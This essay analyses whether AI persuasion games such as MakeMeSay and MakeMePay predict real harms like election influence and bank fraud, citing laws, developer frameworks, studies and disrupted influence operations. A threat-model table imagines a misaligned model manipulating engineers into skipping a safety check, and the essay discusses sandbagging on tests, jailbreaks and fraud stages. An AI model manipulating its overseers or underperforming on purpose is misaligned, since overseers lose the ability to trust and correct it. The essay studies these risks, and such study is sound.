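Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because the effect is enough, a developer can break the ban without meaning any harm. The article separately bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

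This threshold is far lower than Google's or OpenAI's, since significant harm to one person can be enough. It also combines the two kinds of harm that Akbulut and colleagues separate, because the legal test covers both the technique and its result. If a chatbot kept a bank customer flustered on the phone, as the adviser did, the pressure alone would not break the law. The customer would also have to make a decision that she would not otherwise have made and that was likely to cause significant harm. Attitude reversal measures only changes of opinion, which would not qualify without an effect on behaviour.

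The second provision is about much larger harms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act's rules for the most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic risks", alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This risk covers the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Its description also mentions personalised targeting and multi-turn conversations.

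The Code has brought manipulation back into OpenAI's official documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in the EU and California. This framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The Preparedness Framework, which leaves that risk out, remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach.

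The two frameworks also set different thresholds. The newer one counts risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the older one requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer framework's description of manipulation includes damage to democratic processes, so harm to an election does not need a dollar value. But its examples are all political, such as influence operations and election interference. They do not include fraud or, unlike the Code, single out powerful decision-makers. Theft and extortion appear under loss of control, where they refer to a model that acts autonomously.

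OpenAI sets graded risk levels for the other three systemic risks but not for manipulation. Like Google, it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. xAI, by contrast, takes a low MakeMeSay score before release as reassurance. Monitoring observes real attempts on real people, but the harm may have begun by the time it detects one.

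### Four threat models

The frameworks and laws name harms and some targets, but they leave open most of what a threat model has to specify. The table gives a threat model for each of four cases, using illustrative details. Its last row shows which provisions come closest to each case.

| Field | Mass political influence | Fraud and social engineering | Manipulation of a decision-maker | Manipulation of AI developers |
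|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A government that directs a model | A criminal gang that directs a model | A supplier that secretly instructs its AI assistant to favour one policy | A misaligned model |
| Target | Undecided voters in a close election | Customers of one bank | A minister who relies on the assistant for advice | Engineers who test the model's replacement |
| Channel | Social media posts and chatbot conversations | Phone calls in a synthetic voice | Private briefings and chats | Test reports and the company's chat system |
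| Action sought | Vote for one candidate or stay at home | Transfer savings to the gang | Approve the policy | Skip a safety check |
| Duration | Months before the vote | One or two calls | Months of daily use | Days or weeks of a project |
| Number of people | Millions | 2,000 a day | One minister and a few advisers | A handful |
| Damage | A changed election result and lost trust | Stolen savings and distress | Depends on the policy; possibly national | An unsafe model in use and weaker control over later ones |
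| Without AI | Paid human posters and advertising | Human callers who reach 200 people a day | Human advisers and lobbyists | The company gives the testing work to people |
| Closest provisions | Google's manipulation level; the EU Code; OpenAI's governance framework | Article 5; Google's manipulation level if the harm is severe | The EU Code; Google's manipulation level if the context counts as high-stakes | Google's stealth level; OpenAI's "Undermining Safeguards" |

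## What must hold for a game score to be evidence about a harm?

Suppose a developer reports that its model won 80% of its games of MakeMeSay, and a bank wants to know whether fraudsters could use that model against its customers. The score is a reason for alarm only if six things are true:

1. The score reflects what the model can do.
2. A model that succeeds with simulated targets also succeeds with people.
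3. A model that succeeds with willing players also succeeds with wary people who have something to lose.
4. The act that wins the game resembles the harmful act.
5. The model adds to what the fraudsters could do already.
6. The resulting harm is as severe as the threat model specifies.

If any of these premises is false, a high score can overstate the danger. But people also treat a low score as evidence of safety, as xAI did when Grok 4.20 won only 8% of its games. That argument holds only if a model that fails in the game would also fail to manipulate people in real life. This is harder to defend, because a game allows one way of winning, while a fraudster can use any method that works and choose whom to target. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a model that fails to persuade one listener may still persuade a different audience.

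### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A gang can use either of two models to write to bank customers and talk them into making a payment. Model A wins 80% of its games and Model B wins 60%. In the field, 5% of the people contacted reply to Model A, 10% of those who reply comply, and half of the payments pass the bank's checks. Model B does just as well at the last two stages, but 8% of people reply to it. The formula is

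victims per 1,000 contacted = 1,000 × (reply rate) × (compliance rate) × (share of payments that pass).

Model A: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2.5

Model B: 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 4

Model B is the more dangerous of the two, although it is worse at the game. The game could not show this because a simulated target always replies.

Model B would still have more victims than Model A if Model A's skill at the game carried over in full. The example gave both models the same compliance rate, which ignores that skill. Suppose instead that their compliance rates differ in the same proportion as their win rates, 80 to 60. If Model A still gets 10%, Model B gets 7.5%, which gives 3 victims per 1,000. To match Model B's number of victims, Model A would need a compliance rate 1.6 times Model B's, because Model B's reply rate is 1.6 times Model A's.

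### Does the score reflect what the model can do?

Low scores are the main worry here because some come from refusals, which may not last outside the test. Kowal and colleagues measured whether models would try to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, some harmless and some extremely harmful. Many models were often willing to argue for the harmful ones, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, could make models even more willing.

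A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that this "sandbagging" can conceal abilities that appear after release. A low score understates the danger if the model refused or sandbagged.

Evaluators can deal with refusals by testing a model before its safety training, as xAI does, or by reporting refusals separately from losses. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that cannot win and a model that loses on purpose may produce the same transcripts. High scores are more trustworthy in this respect, because a model can't win most of 1,600 games without some skill, although that skill may lie in exploiting a careless judge or a foolish target.

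### Do simulated targets behave like people?

Several researchers have tested the same persuasive messages on people and on models playing people. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) used chatbots and fixed texts to encourage people to protect the environment. They tested these on 1,129 American adults, an equal number of simulated people based on those adults' traits, and 1,200 invented characters. The real people barely changed. On a 100-point scale, belief in climate change rose 7.5 points more among the simulated people than among the real people, and 11.1 points more among the invented characters. Averaged over all three groups, the standard chatbot raised belief only 3.2 points more than a fixed text did, so the error from using simulated people was more than twice the effect under study.

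Some simulated targets are too stubborn rather than too easy to persuade, which makes this error harder to correct. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models each played the poster and judged every reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

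The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of their judgements, but in different directions. Half the replies had persuaded the real poster, but the error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. The same persuader could therefore score high or low depending on which model played the target.

The wording of the instructions matters just as much. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, its acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. All eight models became harder to persuade under this instruction.

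An evaluator might hope to cancel out these quirks by averaging over several simulated targets. Chen and colleagues found, however, that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so an average would preserve the errors that they share. One such error is relevant to fraud. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A caller who poses as a bank relies on both fear and borrowed authority, and a simulated customer might underrate the first and overrate the second. (The evidence on emotion is thin, since only about 1% of the replies relied on emotion alone.)

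These were single replies to a forum post, whereas games involve conversations. Simulated targets have a different weakness in longer exchanges, where they can give in to mere repetition. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models alongside a "naive" persuader that only stated, turn after turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. The naive persuader came second of the six when the target was an ordinary language model, and first when the target also received a map of related beliefs.

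The researchers then built a target whose opinion a program calculates from a small network of linked beliefs, while a language model only interprets the messages and writes the replies. Against that target, the naive persuader came last, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than it had against the other two. The ranking of persuaders therefore changed with the target, which undermines the most natural defence of simulated targets, that they may exaggerate every persuader's success but still rank the persuaders correctly. The experiment didn't test all six persuaders on people, so it can't show which ranking was right, but few people would expect bare repetition to beat a leading model's arguments.

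The same project also found some support for using ordinary simulated targets. The researchers gave each target a real participant's starting beliefs and compared how the target's and the participant's beliefs changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary language model's average error was 0.145, slightly lower than the 0.151 error when a second person with similar starting beliefs was used as the predictor. A simulated target may therefore predict an average change in belief about as well as such a person does. But people who start with similar beliefs can end up far apart, so this is a low standard, and the comparison covered only one claim.

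A low score against an artificial target can also hide real ability. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's 2025 model o3 play the same game against three kinds of target. The persuader had to get the target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and holding back others. In the harder version, the persuader also had to find out what the target knew and wanted.

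One target was a scripted bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In the harder version, o3 persuaded the bot in 6% of games and human persuaders in 29%. When the targets were people who role-played assigned values, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. When the targets followed their own values, the figures were 43% and 37%. The differences between o3 and human persuaders with these two groups are not statistically significant, but o3's increase from 6% with the bot to 51% and 43% with people is large.

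When the human targets played an assigned role, their choices were virtually never worse than the bot's would have been, so they weren't simply more foolish than the bot. But they were more helpful. They volunteered what they wanted, and they may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. The researchers calculated that, given the facts o3 revealed to the role-players, the bot would have yielded in only 2% of those games. An evaluator who had tested o3 only on the bot would have concluded that o3 couldn't persuade anyone who didn't volunteer their wishes. This bot was a script, so the result doesn't show that targets played by language models are also too hard to persuade.

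### Would wary people yield as easily?

The people in these experiments agreed to take part, and most of them had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A bank customer targeted by a phone scam can hang up, and she has reason to be wary because she could lose her savings. If wariness makes people much harder to persuade, a high score overstates the danger.

Even a little wariness seems to make people harder to persuade. In trials by Fan and colleagues, people who had taken a short tutorial on language models had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had not. If the odds fell by as much in MakeMePay, where 32.4% agreed to pay, the rate would drop to about 22%.

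Simulated targets may be less wary than volunteers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 models played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration. When the service agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of pushing back. The most realistic simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for its resemblance to people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The study is indirect evidence about fraud, because nobody in these tests was trying to cheat the customer, but a target that never loses patience would also be easier for a con artist to exploit.

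Simulated users can also err in the opposite direction, by being more cautious than real people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that simulated users often applied security rules too strictly or behaved in an idealised way. In one classic experiment, real users disclosed more about themselves when they had explicit control over their information, but some simulated users disclosed less. A simulated customer like this might end a suspicious call that a real one would continue, and the model's low score would then understate the danger.

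The objection that players are too trusting applies less to Mafia, because its villagers have good reason to doubt one another. Researchers can also raise the stakes for human targets. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models and professional political canvassers tried to persuade people to donate real money to charity. But people have less reason to be suspicious of a charity than of an unexpected call about their savings.

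### Does the act resemble the harm?

A high score overstates the danger when it is harder to get someone to do the harmful act than the act in the game. For example, it is harder to get someone to transfer their savings than to say "crate". If the harm doesn't require the skill that the game tests, as when a propagandist argues openly for a candidate, a low score understates the danger.

The best reply is that a test doesn't have to look like the harm as long as it predicts the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether it does. Evaluators would describe each task by features such as the expertise it requires, how long it takes and how reversible its results are, and use these to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then measure performance on pairs of tasks, one safe and one more worrying, to learn how similar the tasks must be for results on one to predict results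 on the other.

The proposal is still only a plan. Its worked example uses assumed values, and it gives two different standards of success. The main text suggests that a safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, while the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. The three manipulation tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared would probably fail even the weaker standard, since the average correlation between them was 0.03. If scores on one game don't predict scores on a similar game, they are unlikely to predict success in a fraud.

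### What does the model add?

Con artists managed without language models for centuries, so a model that manipulates well may add little to what they can do. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety tests should measure this addition directly. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone).

People working without the model may still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. In the earlier example, the gang that phones bank customers increases its takings from £4,000 to £20,000 a day, so U is 5.

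Ranking threats by the ratio can give different priorities from ranking them by the difference in takings, which here is £16,000. A lone amateur whose income from fraud rises from £10 to £100 a day has a ratio of 10 but does only £90 more damage a day. The ratio becomes infinite when someone could achieve nothing without the model, as might be true of a gang that doesn't speak its victims' language. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has turned a harmless person into a threat, and would give such cases the closest scrutiny.

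To measure uplift, they recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The third group matters because a person may improve on the model's work or just pass it on. MakeMeSay tests only the model by itself, so its win rate can't show whether the model adds anything to what people can do alone.

The study with the canvassers also included experiments on political attitudes, which compared six models with five classes of human persuader across 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. As a group, the models were more persuasive than the experts. One of the six was Grok 4.20, whose low MakeMeSay score had reassured xAI. The combined result doesn't establish how well Grok did by itself, but it is a reason to doubt that a low score in that game rules out unusual persuasive ability. The comparison doesn't measure uplift, since nobody in it used a model as an assistant,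 and changing a political attitude is a different task from stealing money.

### How severe is the effect?

Even a model that adds a great deal may not cause harm on the scale that a safety framework covers. In the invented example, Model B produces 4 victims per 1,000 people contacted. If each victim loses £2,000, the average loss is £8 per person contacted. OpenAI's newer framework covers risks of more than $1 billion (about £750 million) in damage from a single incident. The gang would have to contact nearly 94 million people to do that much damage.

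A high score therefore overstates the danger if the actor can reach only a few ordinary customers, while a low score understates it if the actor can reach millions or if the one person who yields is a minister deciding whether to go to war. Defenders of games can fairly reply that no test of a model could determine the damage, which should be estimated in the threat model.

An uplift ratio also doesn't measure the size of the harm. The ratio is the same for a gang whose takings rise from £4 to £20 as for one whose takings rise from £4,000 to £20,000. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set ratios above which a model must undergo review, but a regulator would need an estimate of the damage as well.

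### Are the games too artificial to be worth running?

Kowal and colleagues write that tests such as MakeMeSay and MakeMePay often use "narrow, artificial scenarios with limited real-world relevance". They add that such tests depend on language models being adequate stand-ins for human minds, an assumption many researchers dispute. The evidence on simulated targets mostly supports this criticism.

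Kowal and colleagues also explain that developers use games because trials with people are slow and expensive, and may be unethical for the most harmful topics. A study that secretly tested persuasion on ChangeMyView users raised serious ethical objections even though it avoided the most dangerous subjects. Kowal and colleagues use simulated targets in their test, but they count the model's attempts to persuade, so the result depends less on how the target reacts.

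Games cost less to run than studies with people, so they can be larger. Moore, Goodman and colleagues ran 7,290 simulated conversations to rank their six persuaders, while their analyses of real people used 255. Games also don't harm people, which is a strong argument for using them to study fraud or recruitment to terrorism. The argument is weaker for persuasion about ordinary political opinions, which researchers have already tested on people in more than 16,000 conversations.

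Games are repeatable only if the target stays the same. In customer-service tests, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that switching the simulated customer from one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to another changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. A developer that updates the model playing the target could mistake the resulting change in score for progress in persuasion.

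Games are cheap to run, but running more of them doesn't remove bias. It gives a more precise estimate of how a model does against the game's particular target, which may be the wrong quantity to measure. Doudkin and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated conversations and kept the four persuasion strategies that worked best, but those strategies had little effect on real people.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers measure uplift in people for a range of models and fit a formula that predicts it from cheap automated tests. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its test scores, and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. Fitting the formula requires human results, but the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list all concern biological or chemical weapons or hacking, and none measures persuasion.

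## Do the scores bear on mass political influence?

A government trying to swing another country's election with a language model has to produce messages, get voters to see them, shift those voters' opinions, keep them shifted until polling day, and do this with enough people to change the result. A campaign that fails completely at any one of these steps will not swing the election.

A game score is evidence about this threat only if the game is relevant to at least one of the five steps. The table shows which game comes closest to each step.

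| Step | Closest game | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Produce messages | Writing paragraphs in support of false claims | Thousands of articles, many languages, invented authors |
| Get voters to see them | None | A simulated target reads everything |
| Shift opinion | Attitude reversal | Real voters |
| Keep the shift until the vote | None | Nobody asks the target again later |
| Shift enough people | None | Each game has one target or a handful |

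MakeMeSay and Mafia aren't in the table because the target in MakeMeSay need not change its mind, and a villager in Mafia has no earlier opinion of the stranger she is judging. Attitude reversal is closer to mass political influence, and researchers have run the same kind of test on tens of thousands of real people.

### What shifts people's opinions

The largest of these projects is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points toward the assigned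 position.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers, could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they are thought to be the same size.

Outsiders can do some of this work themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. They report in *Science* that this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to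 the leading commercial models.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on a developer's pre-release tests. A propagandist may not need the developer's best model, and could instead tune a small, publicly downloadable one for persuasion. The original model's score, in a game or any other test, would then understate the danger.

Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points on average, although Akbulut and colleagues note that studies of personalisation conflict. Telling models to use plenty of facts and evidence helped most, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told them simply to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on long, sympathetic conversations.

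The extra information was less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all the claims in the experiments as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made a larger share of false claims but was no more persuasive.

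These conversations are therefore not purely rational persuasion. In the most persuasive set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, three claims in ten were false, so a voter may reason carefully and still be misled. Those set-ups shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Candidates, and human competitors

An opinion about a policy may be easier to change than a preference between two well-known candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested candidate preferences. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model's instructions were to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to each participant's stated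 preferences, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

The shifts were small. The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reported that, on a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

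Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) produced shifts of about ten points. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the electorate, and no score from a game with a single simulated voter could predict that variation.

Facts again worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the models also made false claims despite instructions to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real politics. It is unclear which way this biases the results, since people who expect persuasion may resist it but have also agreed to listen.

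None of this establishes uplift, because a campaign could hire people to have these conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later project by several of the same researchers, compared models with expert human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models also beat 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, although a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

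The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI and look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive. Of people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

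These results are a strong reason to take the third step seriously. They also suggest that much of the uplift comes from replacing skilled staff, who are scarce and expensive (the canvassers earned £140 an hour).

### Why the games reward something else

The models seem to have won largely by saying more. Against the debaters, they wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

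Short, slow replies differ from long, fast ones in more than the number of claims, so this doesn't prove the claims are the cause. But the number of claims also predicted persuasiveness very closely across the 13 groups of humans and models. In December 2025, AI researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that it was an open question why facts made chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. In the later experiments, human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, which suggests the difference may not exist.

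Listing many facts gives a model no advantage in MakeMeSay, because a long list of facts about wooden containers would soon make the target suspect that the codeword is "crate". A vague question might work much better. A political advocate, by contrast, can state its position in the first message and spend the rest of the conversation defending it.

Mafia gives players few facts to use. In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso has no evidence and can only deny what the detective says. Making more claims may hurt a liar in these games, because if she says she was in the kitchen, another player who was there may know she wasn't. Voters can rarely check a claim against what they saw themselves. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

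Tests of open argument, such as attitude reversal, let a model use facts, but when the simulated voter agrees with almost everyone, the scores don't show how much the facts contributed.

Games may capture a different political skill: getting people to act. Turning out its own supporters often matters more to a campaign than converting opponents, and earlier work cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action than at changing attitudes. Success in MakeMePay requires getting someone to act, so it might seem a better guide to this skill.

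The evidence that the scores bear on mass political influence is weak, and neither the donation experiment nor MakeMePay involves a vote. In the donation experiment, a model and the canvassers asked people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who spoke to the model gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who spoke to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The model was told to explain openly and concretely what a donation would achieve, whereas a con artist in MakeMePay has to find some other way to get the money.

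### How much survives until polling day

A shift in opinion is useful to a campaign only if some of it lasts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants still held between 36% and 42% of the original change a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift remained some weeks later in the study by Lin and colleagues.

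Over longer periods, most of the effect disappears. In September 2026, researchers resurveyed people who had talked with the models, debaters and canvassers five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered again about their political attitudes, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people received a new bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

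A government that wanted to swing an election with single conversations would therefore do best to hold them in the last few weeks. It could also try several with each voter, but these experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect. A game with one conversation and no follow-up provides no evidence about either strategy.

### The problem of attention

All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside one, most people will not spend ten minutes arguing about housing policy with a machine. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model shifts opinion by 10 points, but only 1% of voters ever hold the conversation:

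average shift = (share of voters who hold the conversation) × (shift among them)

0.01 × 10 points = 0.1 points

So a conversation with a large effect on each person who has it moves the electorate by a tenth of a point. If 40% of that change lasts until the vote, 0.04 points remain. Even these figures may overstate the effect on votes, because a voter who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably vote as she would have anyway.

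The campaign could try to make the model more persuasive or get more voters to talk to it. Making the model 70% more persuasive, roughly the difference between the average and the most persuasive set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, would raise the average shift to 0.17 points. Getting 10% of voters to talk to the original model would raise it to a full point. An advertisement only a quarter as persuasive as the conversation would produce an average shift of 1.25 points if half of all voters watched it.

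People may be more willing to talk than this suggests. Participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average. A good persuader may have little trouble keeping a conversation going, but starting one with somebody who hasn't signed up is harder.

Propagandists would benefit if persuasion didn't require conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that on controversial issues in the United States, neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If that holds more widely, a campaign could rely on ordinary posts, which voters would have to read but not answer.

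### What influence operations use models for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations using its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the organisers used Claude mainly for help with one of the five steps, producing material. An advertising agency in France ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, one person used a program that generated fabricated news in batches. A Kenyan operator requested tweets fifty at a time and asked for them to look spontaneous.

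Operators also used Claude for office work. A Russian-speaking operator connected with a radio station in the Central African Republic used it to draft employment contracts that required political loyalty, score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Iranian state-aligned institutions used it for campaign plans, manuals and databases of targets. No persuasion game tests this work, which would otherwise take many people to do.

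Anthropic rated the reach of eight of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. One operation scored one, three scored two, three scored three, and the Central African operation scored four. Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

The operations with the widest reach used state media. The Central African station broadcast every day on FM, and a contributor to Russian state television used Claude to write captions and scripts, at least some of which went on air. Those outlets already had audiences, so the operators did not need persuasive text to attract them. Other operators tried to fake an audience. A company in Istanbul sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for use in Malaysian politics, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's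 account.

One case does involve persuasion in conversation. An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram messages by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

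This operation resembles MakeMeSay more than anything else in the nine cases does, because the model had to conceal something while steering a conversation. But the operation began with an activist's identity and a list of people who trusted him, which solved much of the problem of getting attention before the model wrote anything. A MakeMeSay score doesn't measure how well a model can imitate a particular person or how far that person's friends will believe it.

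Anthropic's findings are limited as evidence about reach. The company can see what people ask Claude to write but relies on outside research to learn what happened to it afterwards. It stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach is partly due to its own intervention. The findings also exclude undetected operations, which may be the most successful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its defences work. However, it chose these cases as the most notable it had found, which makes their lack of engagement more striking.

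The ratings also don't show whether the people who saw the material changed their minds. An operation could reach very few people and persuade most of them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that malicious actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Those tools distribute the content, so a test of the model alone leaves out much of the operation.

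### Is reach or skill the limit?

Some researchers think that reach matters far more than persuasive skill. Ben Tappin, who worked on both of the large British projects, has argued that digital content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. If one post gets a thousand times as many views as another, but no post is more than twice as persuasive as another, an operator should spend its money on getting views. The invented example and the poor engagement that Anthropic found both support the same conclusion.

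Voters may also learn to discount what AI tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. However, research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, so a general distrust of AI may not offer much protection.

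Persuasive skill may matter more to campaigns that already have people's attention. A party with the phone numbers of 100,000 undecided voters can't easily find more of them, but it can make each conversation more persuasive. US political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold the conversations that follow. For such a campaign, a persuader that moves people 13 points instead of 7 nearly doubles the immediate effect, which could matter in a close race.

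Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to influence them, or someone who had secretly gained control of its model, would already have an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the related possibility that companies supplying the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

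Both sides are probably right about different actors. Reach seems to be the main limit for a covert operation that has to build its audience from fake accounts, and a more persuasive model would help it only a little. For a party with a good contact list or a company with a popular chatbot, persuasive skill may be the limit. A test could be useful to such an actor if it measured how far open, factual argument moves real voters and how much of the change lasts for a month, but a MakeMeSay win rate doesn't measure either.

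## Do the scores bear on fraud and social engineering?

A gang may make a good profit by defrauding a hundred people, whereas a campaign that changes only a hundred votes has usually wasted its money. But each fraud takes several steps. The fraudster has to find a target, make contact, gain trust, and get a payment, a click or a password. The attempt also has to pass checks such as a spam filter or a bank's fraud team, and the fraudster has to get away with the proceeds before anyone can recover them. An intrusion by social engineering, in which an attacker tricks an employee into opening up a computer system, has the same stages, with access or data in place of money.

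The table applies the stages to two crimes. In *romance-baiting*, criminals befriend or court a stranger by text message for weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. In *phishing*, they send a message disguised as a legitimate one to get the recipient to click or give up a password. In *spear phishing*, they tailor the message to the recipient.

| Stage | Romance-baiting | Phishing a company's staff | Closest game |
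|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | Look for strangers with savings | Collect names and addresses | None |
| Make contact | A text that seems meant for someone else | An email | None |
| Gain trust | Weeks of friendly messages | A believable sender and request | Rapport tasks |
| Get the payment, click or credential | A deposit on a fake investment site | A click, then a password | MakeMePay, MakeMeSay |
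| Pass the checks | The victim's bank allows the transfer | The spam filter lets the email in | None |
| Withdraw | Launder the money | Use the account before the company locks it | None |

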